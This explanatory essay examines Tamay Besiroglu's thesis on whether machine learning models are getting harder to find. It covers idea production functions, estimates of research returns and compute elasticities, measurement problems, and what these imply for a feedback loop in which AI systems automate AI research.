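# Tamay Besiroglu's "Are models getting harder to find?" and the returns to machine learning research

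## What does it mean for ideas to get harder to find?

In his 2020 Cambridge master's dissertation, *Are models getting harder to find?*, Tamay Besiroglu asked whether each unit of research effort in machine learning produces less progress than it used to. Besiroglu is an AI researcher who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI in 2022. He later announced that he would leave it to lead Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, 2025).

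Besiroglu's title echoes *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a well-known paper on economic growth by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Across industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply.

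Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year throughout, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity falls about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

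According to an analysis published by the OECD, Bloom and colleagues calculate the "effective number" of researchers by dividing research spending by scientists' wages, rather than by counting people. This gives the number of scientists the money could have hired if it had all gone to wages. If spending and wages both double, measured effort stays the same. The measure may overstate the growth of effort, and therefore the fall in productivity, because the last researcher a growing field hires may be less able than the average one.

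Matching the effort to the right technology is harder still. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know how to count the research behind all of them. Software has the same problem. A study of chess programs could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. The faster the count of effort grows, the steeper the measured fall in productivity.

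Ideas can get harder to find without technology advancing more slowly. The essay *Science is getting harder* argues that it is ambiguous whether technological progress is slowing, but that keeping up the pace seems to take more and more work.

### The equation

Economists describe the relation between effort and progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research inputs and the existing level of technology. The economist Charles Jones introduced the most common version in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

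growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, it is usually total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. For software, it is efficiency, so A doubles if a program reaches the same performance with half the computation. I is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. Growth is measured proportionally, so a rise in A from 10 to 11 in a year is a growth rate of 10%, as is a rise from 100 to 110.

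The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research progresses when more people work on it at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress, but with λ at 0.5 it gives only about 1.4 times the rate. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others, so adding people speeds up progress less than proportionally. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found the effect to be fairly strong across published estimates.

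β (beta) describes how fast proportional progress gets harder as technology advances. It is easy to misread, because a positive β does not mean that past discoveries are a hindrance. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives the absolute amount of new technology per year, θ · A^φ · I^λ, where φ (phi) equals 1 − β. When φ is above 0, earlier discoveries help with later ones, which economists call the standing-on-shoulders effect. Suppose β is 0.4, so that φ is 0.6, and technology advances fourfold. The same researchers now add about 2.3 times as much technology per year as before. But they add it to a base four times as large, so the growth rate has dropped to about 57% of what it was. Ideas, in this sense, can get easier to find in absolute terms while exponential growth gets harder to sustain.

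The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. Two older growth models are extreme cases. Paul Romer's 1990 model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth and research productivity never falls. The other sets both exponents to 0, so technology grows at a set rate no matter how many people work on it. Erdil and colleagues note that the findings of Bloom and colleagues fit a model in which both exponents are above 0.

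### Falling productivity in steady growth

Suppose that technology and research effort both grow exponentially, at constant rates g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side has to be constant too. The term I^λ pushes it up at the rate λ · g_I, and the term A^(−β) pulls it down at the rate β · g_A. These must cancel:

λ · g_I = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

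So r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. In steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so the same ratio holds for cumulative effort.

Research productivity is g_A divided by I. Since g_A is constant and I grows exponentially at the rate g_I, research productivity falls at exactly the rate g_I. This rate does not depend on λ or β, so we cannot infer r from the decline alone. The decline is also compatible with progress that never slows.

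A faster fall in research productivity does not imply a lower r. Research productivity in chips fell sharply, yet dividing 35% growth in density by 7% growth in research effort gives an r of about 5. Research productivity fell more slowly across the whole US economy, but the same calculation gives an r well below 1.

In the equation, productivity can fall because technology has advanced, an effect that depends on β, or because more people are working at once, an effect that depends on λ. In steady growth, having more people working at once accounts for a share 1 − λ of the decline and technological advance for the remaining share λ, so each accounts for half if λ is 0.5. Besiroglu's thesis attributes most of the decline in machine learning to researchers working at the same time. Within this equation, that is evidence for a low λ, but it doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, because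 r also depends on β.

Erdil and colleagues call dividing the growth rates the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when λ is small, because it assumes steady growth, which a field with a smaller λ takes longer to reach. When effort starts to grow quickly, λ · g_I exceeds β · g_A and progress speeds up, until faster-improving technology raises β · g_A enough to restore the balance. If λ is 0.5 and effort grows 20% a year, a field needs roughly seven or eight years to close half of a small gap between its current growth rate and the steady one. A young field whose workforce has just started growing quickly may be far from that steady state.

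### When AI systems do the research

The value of r matters for AI because of a possible feedback loop. If AI systems could do AI research, they would improve AI software, and better software would mean more or better AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs this loop against the diminishing returns that arise because researchers make the easiest improvements first. In a software intelligence explosion, the loop makes software progress accelerate even though the stock of chips stays fixed.

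The equation shows which force wins. Let A be software efficiency, and suppose AI systems do all of the research. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems at the same level of ability, so effective research effort is proportional to A. Putting A in the place of I, and folding the constant of proportionality into θ, gives:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · A^λ = θ · A^(λ−β)

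If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it accelerates depends on their difference. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last one. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time. Steady growth under human researchers would look the same in both cases, because its rate depends only on the ratio. Estimating the exponents separately therefore requires data from a period when growth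 was not steady.

The derivation makes the strong assumptions that λ and β are the same for AI research as for human research and that researchers are the only input. Erdil and colleagues point out that the computing power used for experiments may also drive software progress, and this input would not grow with A if the stock of chips were held fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that some of the progress in one area of software may come from software progress elsewhere. If so, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration, because it credits researchers in that area with gains that others produced.

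Two invented cases, both with λ = 0.5, show how much can depend on a small difference in β. The first two rows under r describe steady growth with human researchers, whose effort grows 20% a year. The last two describe the feedback loop, with AI systems doing all the research.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Human research: yearly growth of technology | 26% | 16% |
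| Human research: productivity after ten years, as a share of its starting level | 16% | 16% |
| AI research: length of each doubling compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
| AI research: time for ten doublings if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

With β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and the equation implies that A reaches infinity after about 15 years. A real technology would first hit some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the minimum computation a task requires.

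With β at 0.6, the feedback loop fades out gradually. The growth rate drifts down towards zero, but A never stops rising, and software efficiency still improves about a thousandfold in 14 years. The loop makes a large difference even though r is below 1. If research effort stayed constant instead of growing with A, each doubling would take about 52% longer than the last, rather than 7%.

During the years of human research, effort grows about sixfold in both fields, so productivity falls to 16% of its starting level in both. An economist who had only the productivity series could not tell which field would accelerate once AI systems took over the research. The growth rate of technology does distinguish them, because it is 26% a year in one field, above the 20% growth in effort, and 16% a year in the other, below it. But these gaps are only a few percentage points a year, and an error of that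 size in measuring either technology or effort could put a field on the wrong side of the threshold.

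## What did the 2020 thesis measure and find?

Besiroglu measured progress with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare machine learning models. A computer vision benchmark, for example, might give every model the same photographs and record the share it labels correctly. He collected the best results on 93 benchmarks, mostly in computer vision and language processing, and estimated the research effort behind them from publication data. He then fitted an idea production function to these data to see how progress depended on effort and on the level the technology had already reached.

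Benchmarks make it easier to match research effort to results. New records in image recognition, for example, come largely from people who publish on image recognition, whereas research in several fields lowered the price of light.

Separating λ from β is harder, because data from steady growth determine only their ratio. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in the US data that Bloom and colleagues had used, where the two series have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating the exponents separately, the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. A collection of 93 benchmarks may give better estimates, because effort and progress need not move together on all of them.

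### Crowding and falling productivity

Besiroglu presented his results in an online thread in November 2020. He reported a strong stepping-on-toes effect (λ well below 1) and a positive standing-on-shoulders effect (φ above 0). On balance, research productivity was falling by 4% to 26% a year, depending on the subfield and the statistical model.

At the low end of Besiroglu's range, research productivity falls 4% a year and halves in about 17 years. At the high end, it falls 26% a year and halves in 2.3 years. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, 5% a year, is near the low end. After a decade, a subfield would need 1.5 times as much research effort to keep up its pace of progress at the low end, and about 20 times as much at the high end.

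Technological advance and crowding each add a term to the decline:

yearly fall in research productivity = β · g_A + (1 − λ) · g_I

Suppose that technology improves 10% a year, effort grows 20% a year, β is 0.4 and λ is 0.3. Productivity then falls about 18% a year, and crowding accounts for 14 of those points, which would disappear at once if the workforce stopped growing. Most of the decline in such a field comes from adding people faster than it can use them well, rather than from running out of ideas.

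*Position* (2024), a paper that urges machine learning researchers to publish negative results, describes how this happens. The field has so many researchers that even those in specialised areas end up working on the same problems and reaching similar conclusions. Most failed attempts go unpublished, so other groups repeat them, often using a great deal of computing power.

These findings don't determine r. For a φ between 0 and 1, r is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. With λ at 0.3, a φ of 0.5 gives an r of 0.6, while a φ of 0.8 gives 1.5. Both pairs are consistent with strong crowding and helpful past discoveries.

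### Ceilings and units

No model can score above 100% accuracy. Once the best models reach 98%, even excellent research can add only two points, so research productivity will seem to fall sharply even if researchers keep finding good ideas. Besiroglu therefore estimated how fast productivity would have fallen if this ceiling had not limited progress. Most of the estimates were still declines of at least 10% a year.

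If a subfield's effort grew 15% a year, its research productivity would fall 13% a year even if progress never slowed. The ceiling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, but the result depends heavily on how fast effort really grew.

Later work also suggests that ceilings were not yet a serious problem in this period. Epoch AI's 2023 paper *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* modelled how records improve over time and found that machine learning benchmarks were not close to saturation.

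The choice of unit matters even when a benchmark has plenty of room left for improvement. Suppose the best accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and then 93.75%, with the same research effort behind each step. Accuracy has grown by 50%, 17% and 7%, so research productivity appears to have fallen by 86%. But each step also halves the error rate, so productivity is constant if progress is measured as the percentage reduction in the error rate.

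Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a unit for which exponentially growing effort would eventually produce exponentially growing technology. This narrows the options but assumes the equation is right. Software also improves unevenly, since a new method may save a lot of computation on large problems and little on small ones. Any single number for its efficiency is therefore an average that depends on which tasks are chosen.

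The choice of units matters most for r, because the feedback loop's threshold of 1 applies to r measured on software efficiency, and doubling a benchmark measure can be much harder than doubling efficiency. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, cite experiments in which the performance of a given kind of model rises with training computation raised to a power of roughly 0.05 to 0.15. At a power of 0.1, doubling performance takes about a thousand times as much computation, or ten doublings of software efficiency. An r of 0.15 measured on performance would then correspond to an r of 1.5 measured on efficiency.

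The same conversion divides β by ten but leaves λ, the stepping-on-toes parameter, unchanged. The estimate of λ is therefore less sensitive to this choice than the estimate of φ, and any r calculated directly from benchmark scores needs to be converted before it can be compared with 1.

### Papers as a measure of effort

Publication data can also produce a low λ when there is little crowding. Erdil and colleagues describe how this can happen with patents. If a change in the law leads companies to file more patents without doing more research, measured effort rises but progress does not respond, so the estimated λ is very low. The same could happen with papers, because researchers may publish more when universities reward it or when new conferences open. Some of the crowding that Besiroglu found could therefore be noise in his measure of effort.

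The problem also arises outside machine learning. Using Bloom and colleagues' US data, Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out a λ of exactly 0, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity growth. In their study of computer chess, they also warn that effort may follow progress, because people join a field when it looks promising. This can bias the estimated effect of research in either direction.

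Publication counts would mislead far more today than in 2020. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the largest server on which scientists post papers before peer review, about doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier, and notes that submissions per author are rising sharply.

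In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The increase is steepest in AI. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. Some of the new submissions are "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several papers.

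If an economist measured research effort by total arXiv submissions, and science advanced at a steady rate, research productivity would appear to fall 29% a year, because submissions have grown about 40% a year since 2024. That is faster than the top of Besiroglu's range, and the apparent fall would occur even if nobody had joined the field. If the economist counted only submissions in the AI category, the apparent fall would be at least 59% a year.

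Some of the growth in papers reflects real research. Avasthi (2026), who opposes arXiv's limit, argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. If she is right, effective research effort has risen too, but the number of papers doesn't show by how much. In their later estimates for several areas of software, Erdil and colleagues counted distinct authors instead of papers. Their estimates therefore don't rise when one person writes more papers, but an author who directs a large team of AI agents still counts as one researcher.

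Papers also provide evidence that does not depend on their number. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the number of authors and references per paper between 1983 and 2023. It covers 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, and 1,422 prominent arXiv papers. Both measures rose, and did so faster in the arXiv papers. The post attributes this to a growing "burden of knowledge": as a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before contributing, so researchers specialise and work in larger teams.

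A commenter objected that authorship customs may have changed instead, since graduate students now have to produce more papers and can do so by putting their names on each other's. The commenter also expected that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. The author replied that the original wording had been too strong and that the data were only weak evidence, though academic custom doesn't as easily explain the larger teams on patents.

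I would also expect a burden of knowledge to appear in β, because that burden grows with the stock of past discoveries. Besiroglu attributes most of the decline to crowding, which works through λ, so the longer reference lists do little to support his main finding.

### The missing computers

Publication data cover researchers but not the computers they use. In machine learning, computing power has grown along with the workforce, and better results often come from training larger models. Leaving computing power out of the equation attributes some of those gains to researchers, so the estimated λ comes out too high. Noisy paper counts make λ too low, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

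Douglas and Verstyuk include both inputs. They estimate the stock of computing power in the United States from investment in computers, the price of computation and the rate at which machines wear out or become obsolete. For labour, they use the number of people employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. Their equation is:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

In this equation, Y is AI research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is a productivity term, not the level of technology. Doubling computing power raises output by about 15%, and doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 74%.

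Douglas and Verstyuk nevertheless call Moore's law the dominant driver of progress, because computing power doubled about every two years. That growth alone is enough to double output every ten years. The number of researchers would have to grow about 9% a year to contribute as much.

They compare the equation with six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, computer chess ratings, a language benchmark, an image benchmark and their own index, which combines results from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. The R² ranges from 0.66 for the image benchmark to 0.93 for patents, where 1 is a perfect fit. They fitted only the height of each curve and took its slope from the equation. Still, series that all trend upwards often fit each other fairly well, and some of these are short. The language benchmark has only nine observations.

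Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the whole period, as the growth of computing power would suggest. The combined index and chess ratings doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the equation predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing power is constant, but they suspect it has risen. Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips for AI, and its revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

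With an exponent of 0.2, a sixfold rise in AI's share would add only about 43% to output over those 12 years, far too little to close the gap. The computation used to train leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If all the computing power in AI research had grown that fast, output would have doubled every two and a half years, which would come closer to closing the gap. But the computation behind a few record-breaking models may have grown much faster than the total.

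The index avoids the ceiling problem by adding new benchmarks as they appear. It rises with the average size of improvements and with the number of improvements relative to the number of benchmarks added in the past year. A busier field can therefore raise the index without making larger advances, so the index partly reflects research effort as well as progress.

The equation cannot be used to test whether research productivity fell as Besiroglu reported. It has no term for progress getting harder as technology advances, and it assumes that doubling researchers and computing power together doubles output, which would be false if crowding were strong. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent of 0.8 on researchers from the share of value added that went to employees in the US scientific research and development industry in 2017, not from data on AI progress, so it is not evidence against crowding.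 In a competitive market, that share should equal the exponent, but the industry includes laboratories of every kind, most of which do not train neural networks.

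## What did the work with Emery-Xu and Thompson add?

Besiroglu's later study with Emery-Xu and Thompson, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), added computing power to the equation as a research input alongside people. They examined how heavily research in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, depends on computing power, and then worked out what would happen to economic growth if other sciences came to depend on it as heavily. Nicholas Emery-Xu was in the economics department at UCLA, and Neil Thompson belonged to MIT FutureTech, a group that studies how advances in computing affect society. The study began as a preprint, and Research Professional News (2024) reported its publication in the journal *Research Policy*.

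The preprint does not cite the thesis or re-estimate its results. The thesis followed research productivity over time, whereas the preprint compares teams that published in the same year. Its equation is:

new technology per year = B · A^φ · C^b · S^c

A is the level of technology, C is computing power, S is the research talent of the team, and B is a constant. The compute elasticity, b, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress from 1% more computing power. The researcher elasticity, c, is the percentage rise from 1% more research talent.

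### How the study measured progress and talent

The regressions use 136 results from 2012 to 2021: 96 from ImageNet, a test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and 40 from MS COCO, in which a model finds and labels the objects in a picture. Many papers do not state how much computation they used, so Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated it from the model's design and the number of training examples, or from the type of chip and the training time.

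Because accuracy has a ceiling, the preprint converts it to technology with a logistic curve, P = A/(1 + A), where P is accuracy and A is technology. Solving for A gives P/(1 − P), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model with 90% accuracy has an A of 9, and a model with 95% has an A of 19. Small gains in accuracy near the ceiling therefore count as large advances. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies A by about 2.1, as does going from 50% to 68%. The preprint measures a team's progress as its improvement over a baseline, which is the median performance of the models that papers on the task used for comparison.

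To measure talent, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications. Its inputs included each author's publications and citations, along with the ranking and grant income of their institution. The network was trained to predict how often other papers would cite the publication and how prestigious a journal or conference would accept it. All the information about the team passed through a single unit in the middle of the network, which compressed it into one number. The researchers use that number as the talent score.

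On 4,081 publications kept out of training, the score explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations. It also worked for teams of junior researchers, whose citation counts provide very little information. But citations are an imperfect measure of scientific merit, and researchers may cite a paper from a famous laboratory because of the laboratory's name.

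The regressions include a separate constant for each year, which absorbs the level of technology that all teams could build on that year. This isolates the effects of computing power and talent, but it means that the regressions do not estimate φ. β cannot be calculated without φ, so the study gives no value for r, the returns to research effort.

### What the regressions found

The table gives the range of estimates for each task and for both tasks pooled. The authors prefer the pooled estimates, which use the most data.

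| | Image classification | Object detection | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 96 | 40 | 136 |
| Compute elasticity, b | 0.111 to 0.140 | 0.246 to 0.253 | 0.145 to 0.176 |
| Researcher elasticity, c | 0.246 to 0.350 | 0.319 to 0.352 | 0.278 to 0.298 |
| Implied share of spending on computing | 29% to 31% | 41% to 44% | 34% to 37% |
| Projected US productivity growth | 1.6% to 1.8% | 3.1% to 3.9% | 2.1% to 2.4% |

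In the pooled estimates, a team with twice the computing power of another makes progress 11% to 13% faster, and a team with twice the talent makes progress 21% to 23% faster. Doubling both speeds up progress by only 34% to 39%. These steep diminishing returns come from making a single project larger, which is different from the crowding between teams in the thesis. A field can avoid them by running more projects instead of bigger ones, although that may mean more duplication.

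In economic theory, a firm in a competitive market that wants the most progress for its money divides its spending in proportion to the elasticities, so the implied share for computing is b/(b + c). Across all the models, this share is between 29% and 44%. By contrast, equipment usually accounts for less than 20% of research spending in US science and engineering. In 2020 it accounted for about 6% overall, and for as much as 14% in chemistry and 15% in physics.

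The comparison is between what a firm ought to spend on computing and what universities did spend on equipment, so some of the gap may reflect universities spending too little. The estimate also depends on the scale of the talent score, since talent, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, has no natural unit. If doubling a team's real talent raised its score by only 50%, the researcher elasticity would be 0.16 instead of 0.278, and the computing share would be 47% instead of 34%. If doubling real talent tripled the score, the share would be 25%. That is still well above the usual share in science, so the finding that deep learning relies unusually heavily on capital is more secure than the exact percentage.

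### From computing power to economic growth

The number of researchers depends on population, but a richer economy can buy more machines. If machines become more important to research, faster technical progress raises output, and higher output pays for more machines, which speed up progress again.

In steady growth, the amount of capital keeps pace with output, so it grows at g + n, where g is the growth rate of technology and n is that of the labour force. Technology grows steadily only if the growth in research inputs offsets the rising difficulty of research:

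b · (g + n) + c · n = (1 − φ) · g

Solving for g gives:

g = n · (b + c)/(1 − b − φ)

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson set φ to 0.5 and c to 0.4, in line with earlier studies. With those values, a computing share of 34% to 37% implies that b is between 0.21 and 0.24. If labour grows 1% a year, productivity then grows 2.1% to 2.4% a year. US productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1948 and 2021, so the widespread use of deep learning in research would make it grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

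Research productivity still falls about 1% a year in this projection, while the number of researchers rises at the same rate. Growth is permanently faster only because the stock of machines grows faster than the number of researchers. If the labour force grew 0.5% a year instead of 1%, projected growth would be only 1.0% to 1.2%, no better than the historical average.

The values of b are higher in the projection than in the regressions, because the authors carried over the computing share and not the elasticities themselves. Putting the pooled elasticities into the formula gives growth of 1.2% to 1.5%. The same formula gives 0.9% for research with the usual 6% capital share, so growth would still accelerate, but by much less. There is a case for using the share, because the elasticities describe what happens when one project gets larger, whereas an economy can also run more projects. But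 the headline result, a near-doubling of growth, depends on this choice.

The growth rate depends even more on how close b + φ is to 1. With φ at 0.5, growth is 0.8% if b is 0, 2% if b is 0.2, 3.5% if b is 0.3, 8% if b is 0.4, and 17% if b is 0.45. If b is 0.5, the denominator is zero and the model has no steady growth rate, because each round of investment speeds up progress enough to fund a larger one.

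The value of φ matters just as much, and economists know little about it. If b is 0.22, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces growth from 2.2% to 1.6%, and raising it to 0.6 increases growth to 3.4%. Estimates in the preprint's survey of earlier research run from 0.02 to 1.44. The model shows convincingly that heavier use of capital in research could speed up growth, but the evidence doesn't support a range as narrow as 2.1% to 2.4%.

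### Better ideas or bigger models

A team can improve its accuracy by inventing a better method or by using more computation with a known one, for instance by renting ten times as many chips. The preprint counts both as new technology. But only a better method adds to the stock of ideas that other researchers can use, which A represents in the growth model.

Besiroglu and colleagues control for whether a model used extra training data and whether it re-implemented earlier work, but neither control removes the direct benefit of scale. They also note that their equation implies a power law between computation and error, which matches the scaling laws that machine learning researchers have found. Those laws describe what happens when roughly the same method gets more computation, so we would expect this match if much of the estimated compute elasticity came from bigger models.

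Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson make this problem worse by counting only the computation used in the final training run. Researchers usually do many smaller runs first to find out which ideas work, and this experimental computation is closer to a research input. They reply that leaving it out does no harm if it is a constant fraction of the total. If the fraction varies, the omission adds noise, which would make the estimated compute elasticity too low. This is a fair reply about measurement error, but it doesn't separate the two ways in which computation raises accuracy, which would require data on the experiments behind each method.

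The sample may also overstate the role of computing power, because it includes only papers that reported enough detail to estimate the computation. The authors suspect that these papers used more computation than average and used it more efficiently. They expect the bias to be small, partly because leading conferences encourage all researchers to report these details. They add that efficient training takes skill, so the estimated researcher elasticity may also be too high, which makes the effect on the computing share unclear.

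### Can computers stand in for researchers?

The growth projection assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, is 1, so computing's share of spending stays the same however much computing power there is. If σ is below 1, researchers become the bottleneck as computing power grows, and computing's share falls.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson tested whether σ is 1 by adding a term to the regression that measures the gap between a team's computing power and its talent. If σ is 1, the term has no effect. They also re-estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates clustered tightly around 1, though they were slightly above it for image classification and the pooled data.

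This tight clustering shows that the estimate varies little with the choice of papers, but resampling cannot correct a fault that all of the papers share, such as the missing experimental runs. The regression is also an approximation that works best when σ is close to 1. Every team in the data had both human researchers and computers, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if computing power grew far beyond what human researchers could direct.

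Evidence from other parts of the economy suggests a lower σ. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If σ were 0.7 in research and computing power per researcher rose tenfold, a computing share of 35% would fall to about 17%, within the normal range for science today. The value of σ also matters for a software intelligence explosion.

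### Beyond computer vision

The projection extrapolates from two computer vision tasks to all of science. Besiroglu and colleagues defend this by arguing that deep learning uses similar methods in every field. Their data cover several kinds of neural network, including transformers, which also work well on language, chemistry and biology. They concede that data are unusually plentiful in computer vision, whereas in fields such as protein research each example can require expensive laboratory work. But they expect companies to pay for better data, simulations and sensors where research is valuable enough.

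These replies make it plausible that the estimates apply to other uses of deep learning, but do less to show that they apply to whole sciences. An image model's predictions can be scored in seconds, but a chemist with a promising molecule still has to make and test it.

Thompson also co-wrote *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which found that scientists who use AI report saving almost seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. But the bottleneck in their work is moving towards physical experiments and validation. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall notes that the survey may over-represent frequent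 AI users because it recruited people through online panels.

Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. The burden varies by field. AI systems have already solved open problems in mathematics, where a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein in a living system.

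Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI can speed up a field based on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. Suppose a project spends half its time on computation and analysis and half on experiments, and the two cannot overlap. Making the computational half ten times faster speeds up the project only 1.8-fold, and even instant computation would only double its speed. A field with projects like this would gain less from computing power than image recognition did.

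Scientists' current use of AI also differs from what the projection assumes. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Such help may save a lot of time, but it does not show that research itself has come to depend on large amounts of computation the way computer vision does.

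### How much growth comes from research?

Epoch AI challenges the growth model's more basic assumption that technology improves only through research. It estimates that formal research and development accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of annual US productivity growth since 1988, half of the total. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge may explain much of the rest. If the projected acceleration applied only to the half that comes from research, US growth would rise from 1.2% to about 1.7% or 1.8%, rather than to between 2.1% and 2.4%.

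Epoch AI argues that AI will therefore create most of its value by doing ordinary work. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating labour in general would bring far larger gains. Research is also harder to automate than it seems. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, Epoch AI judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. By the time AI systems could do all 14, they could also do most other jobs.

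This argument is about where most of the value will come from, so it can be right even if AI makes research much faster. Epoch AI accepts that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. The preprint projects a smaller gain because it considers human scientists with more computing power, not a technology that replaces them.

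Some economists expect much smaller gains. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% in total over ten years. The preprint projects that AI would add 9% to 13% over a ten-year period once its effect is fully in place. Most of the gap arises because Acemoglu leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of science, which is the only effect the preprint considers.

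## How do models of an intelligence explosion use these estimates?

A feedback loop in AI research accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Neither the thesis nor the study with Emery-Xu and Thompson gives a value for r. Erdil and colleagues estimated it in 2024 for five areas of software:

| Area of software | Estimate of r | 90% range | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort |
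|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources, and SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The range for chess follows from its standard error of 0.15.

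Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests per day. They converted gains in playing strength into the computing time that would have had the same effect, giving 255 measurements of efficiency. Effort and efficiency did not rise in step, so the data separate the two exponents fairly well. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. The estimate of r is below 1, but only by slightly more than one standard error.

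Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% gives an r of 2.4, a very different answer, but this assumes steady growth. With the fitted exponents, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. At the actual 55%, the effect of rising difficulty, β · g_A, is almost three times the effect of growing effort, λ · g_I, so the equation implies that progress was slowing. The average also includes a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

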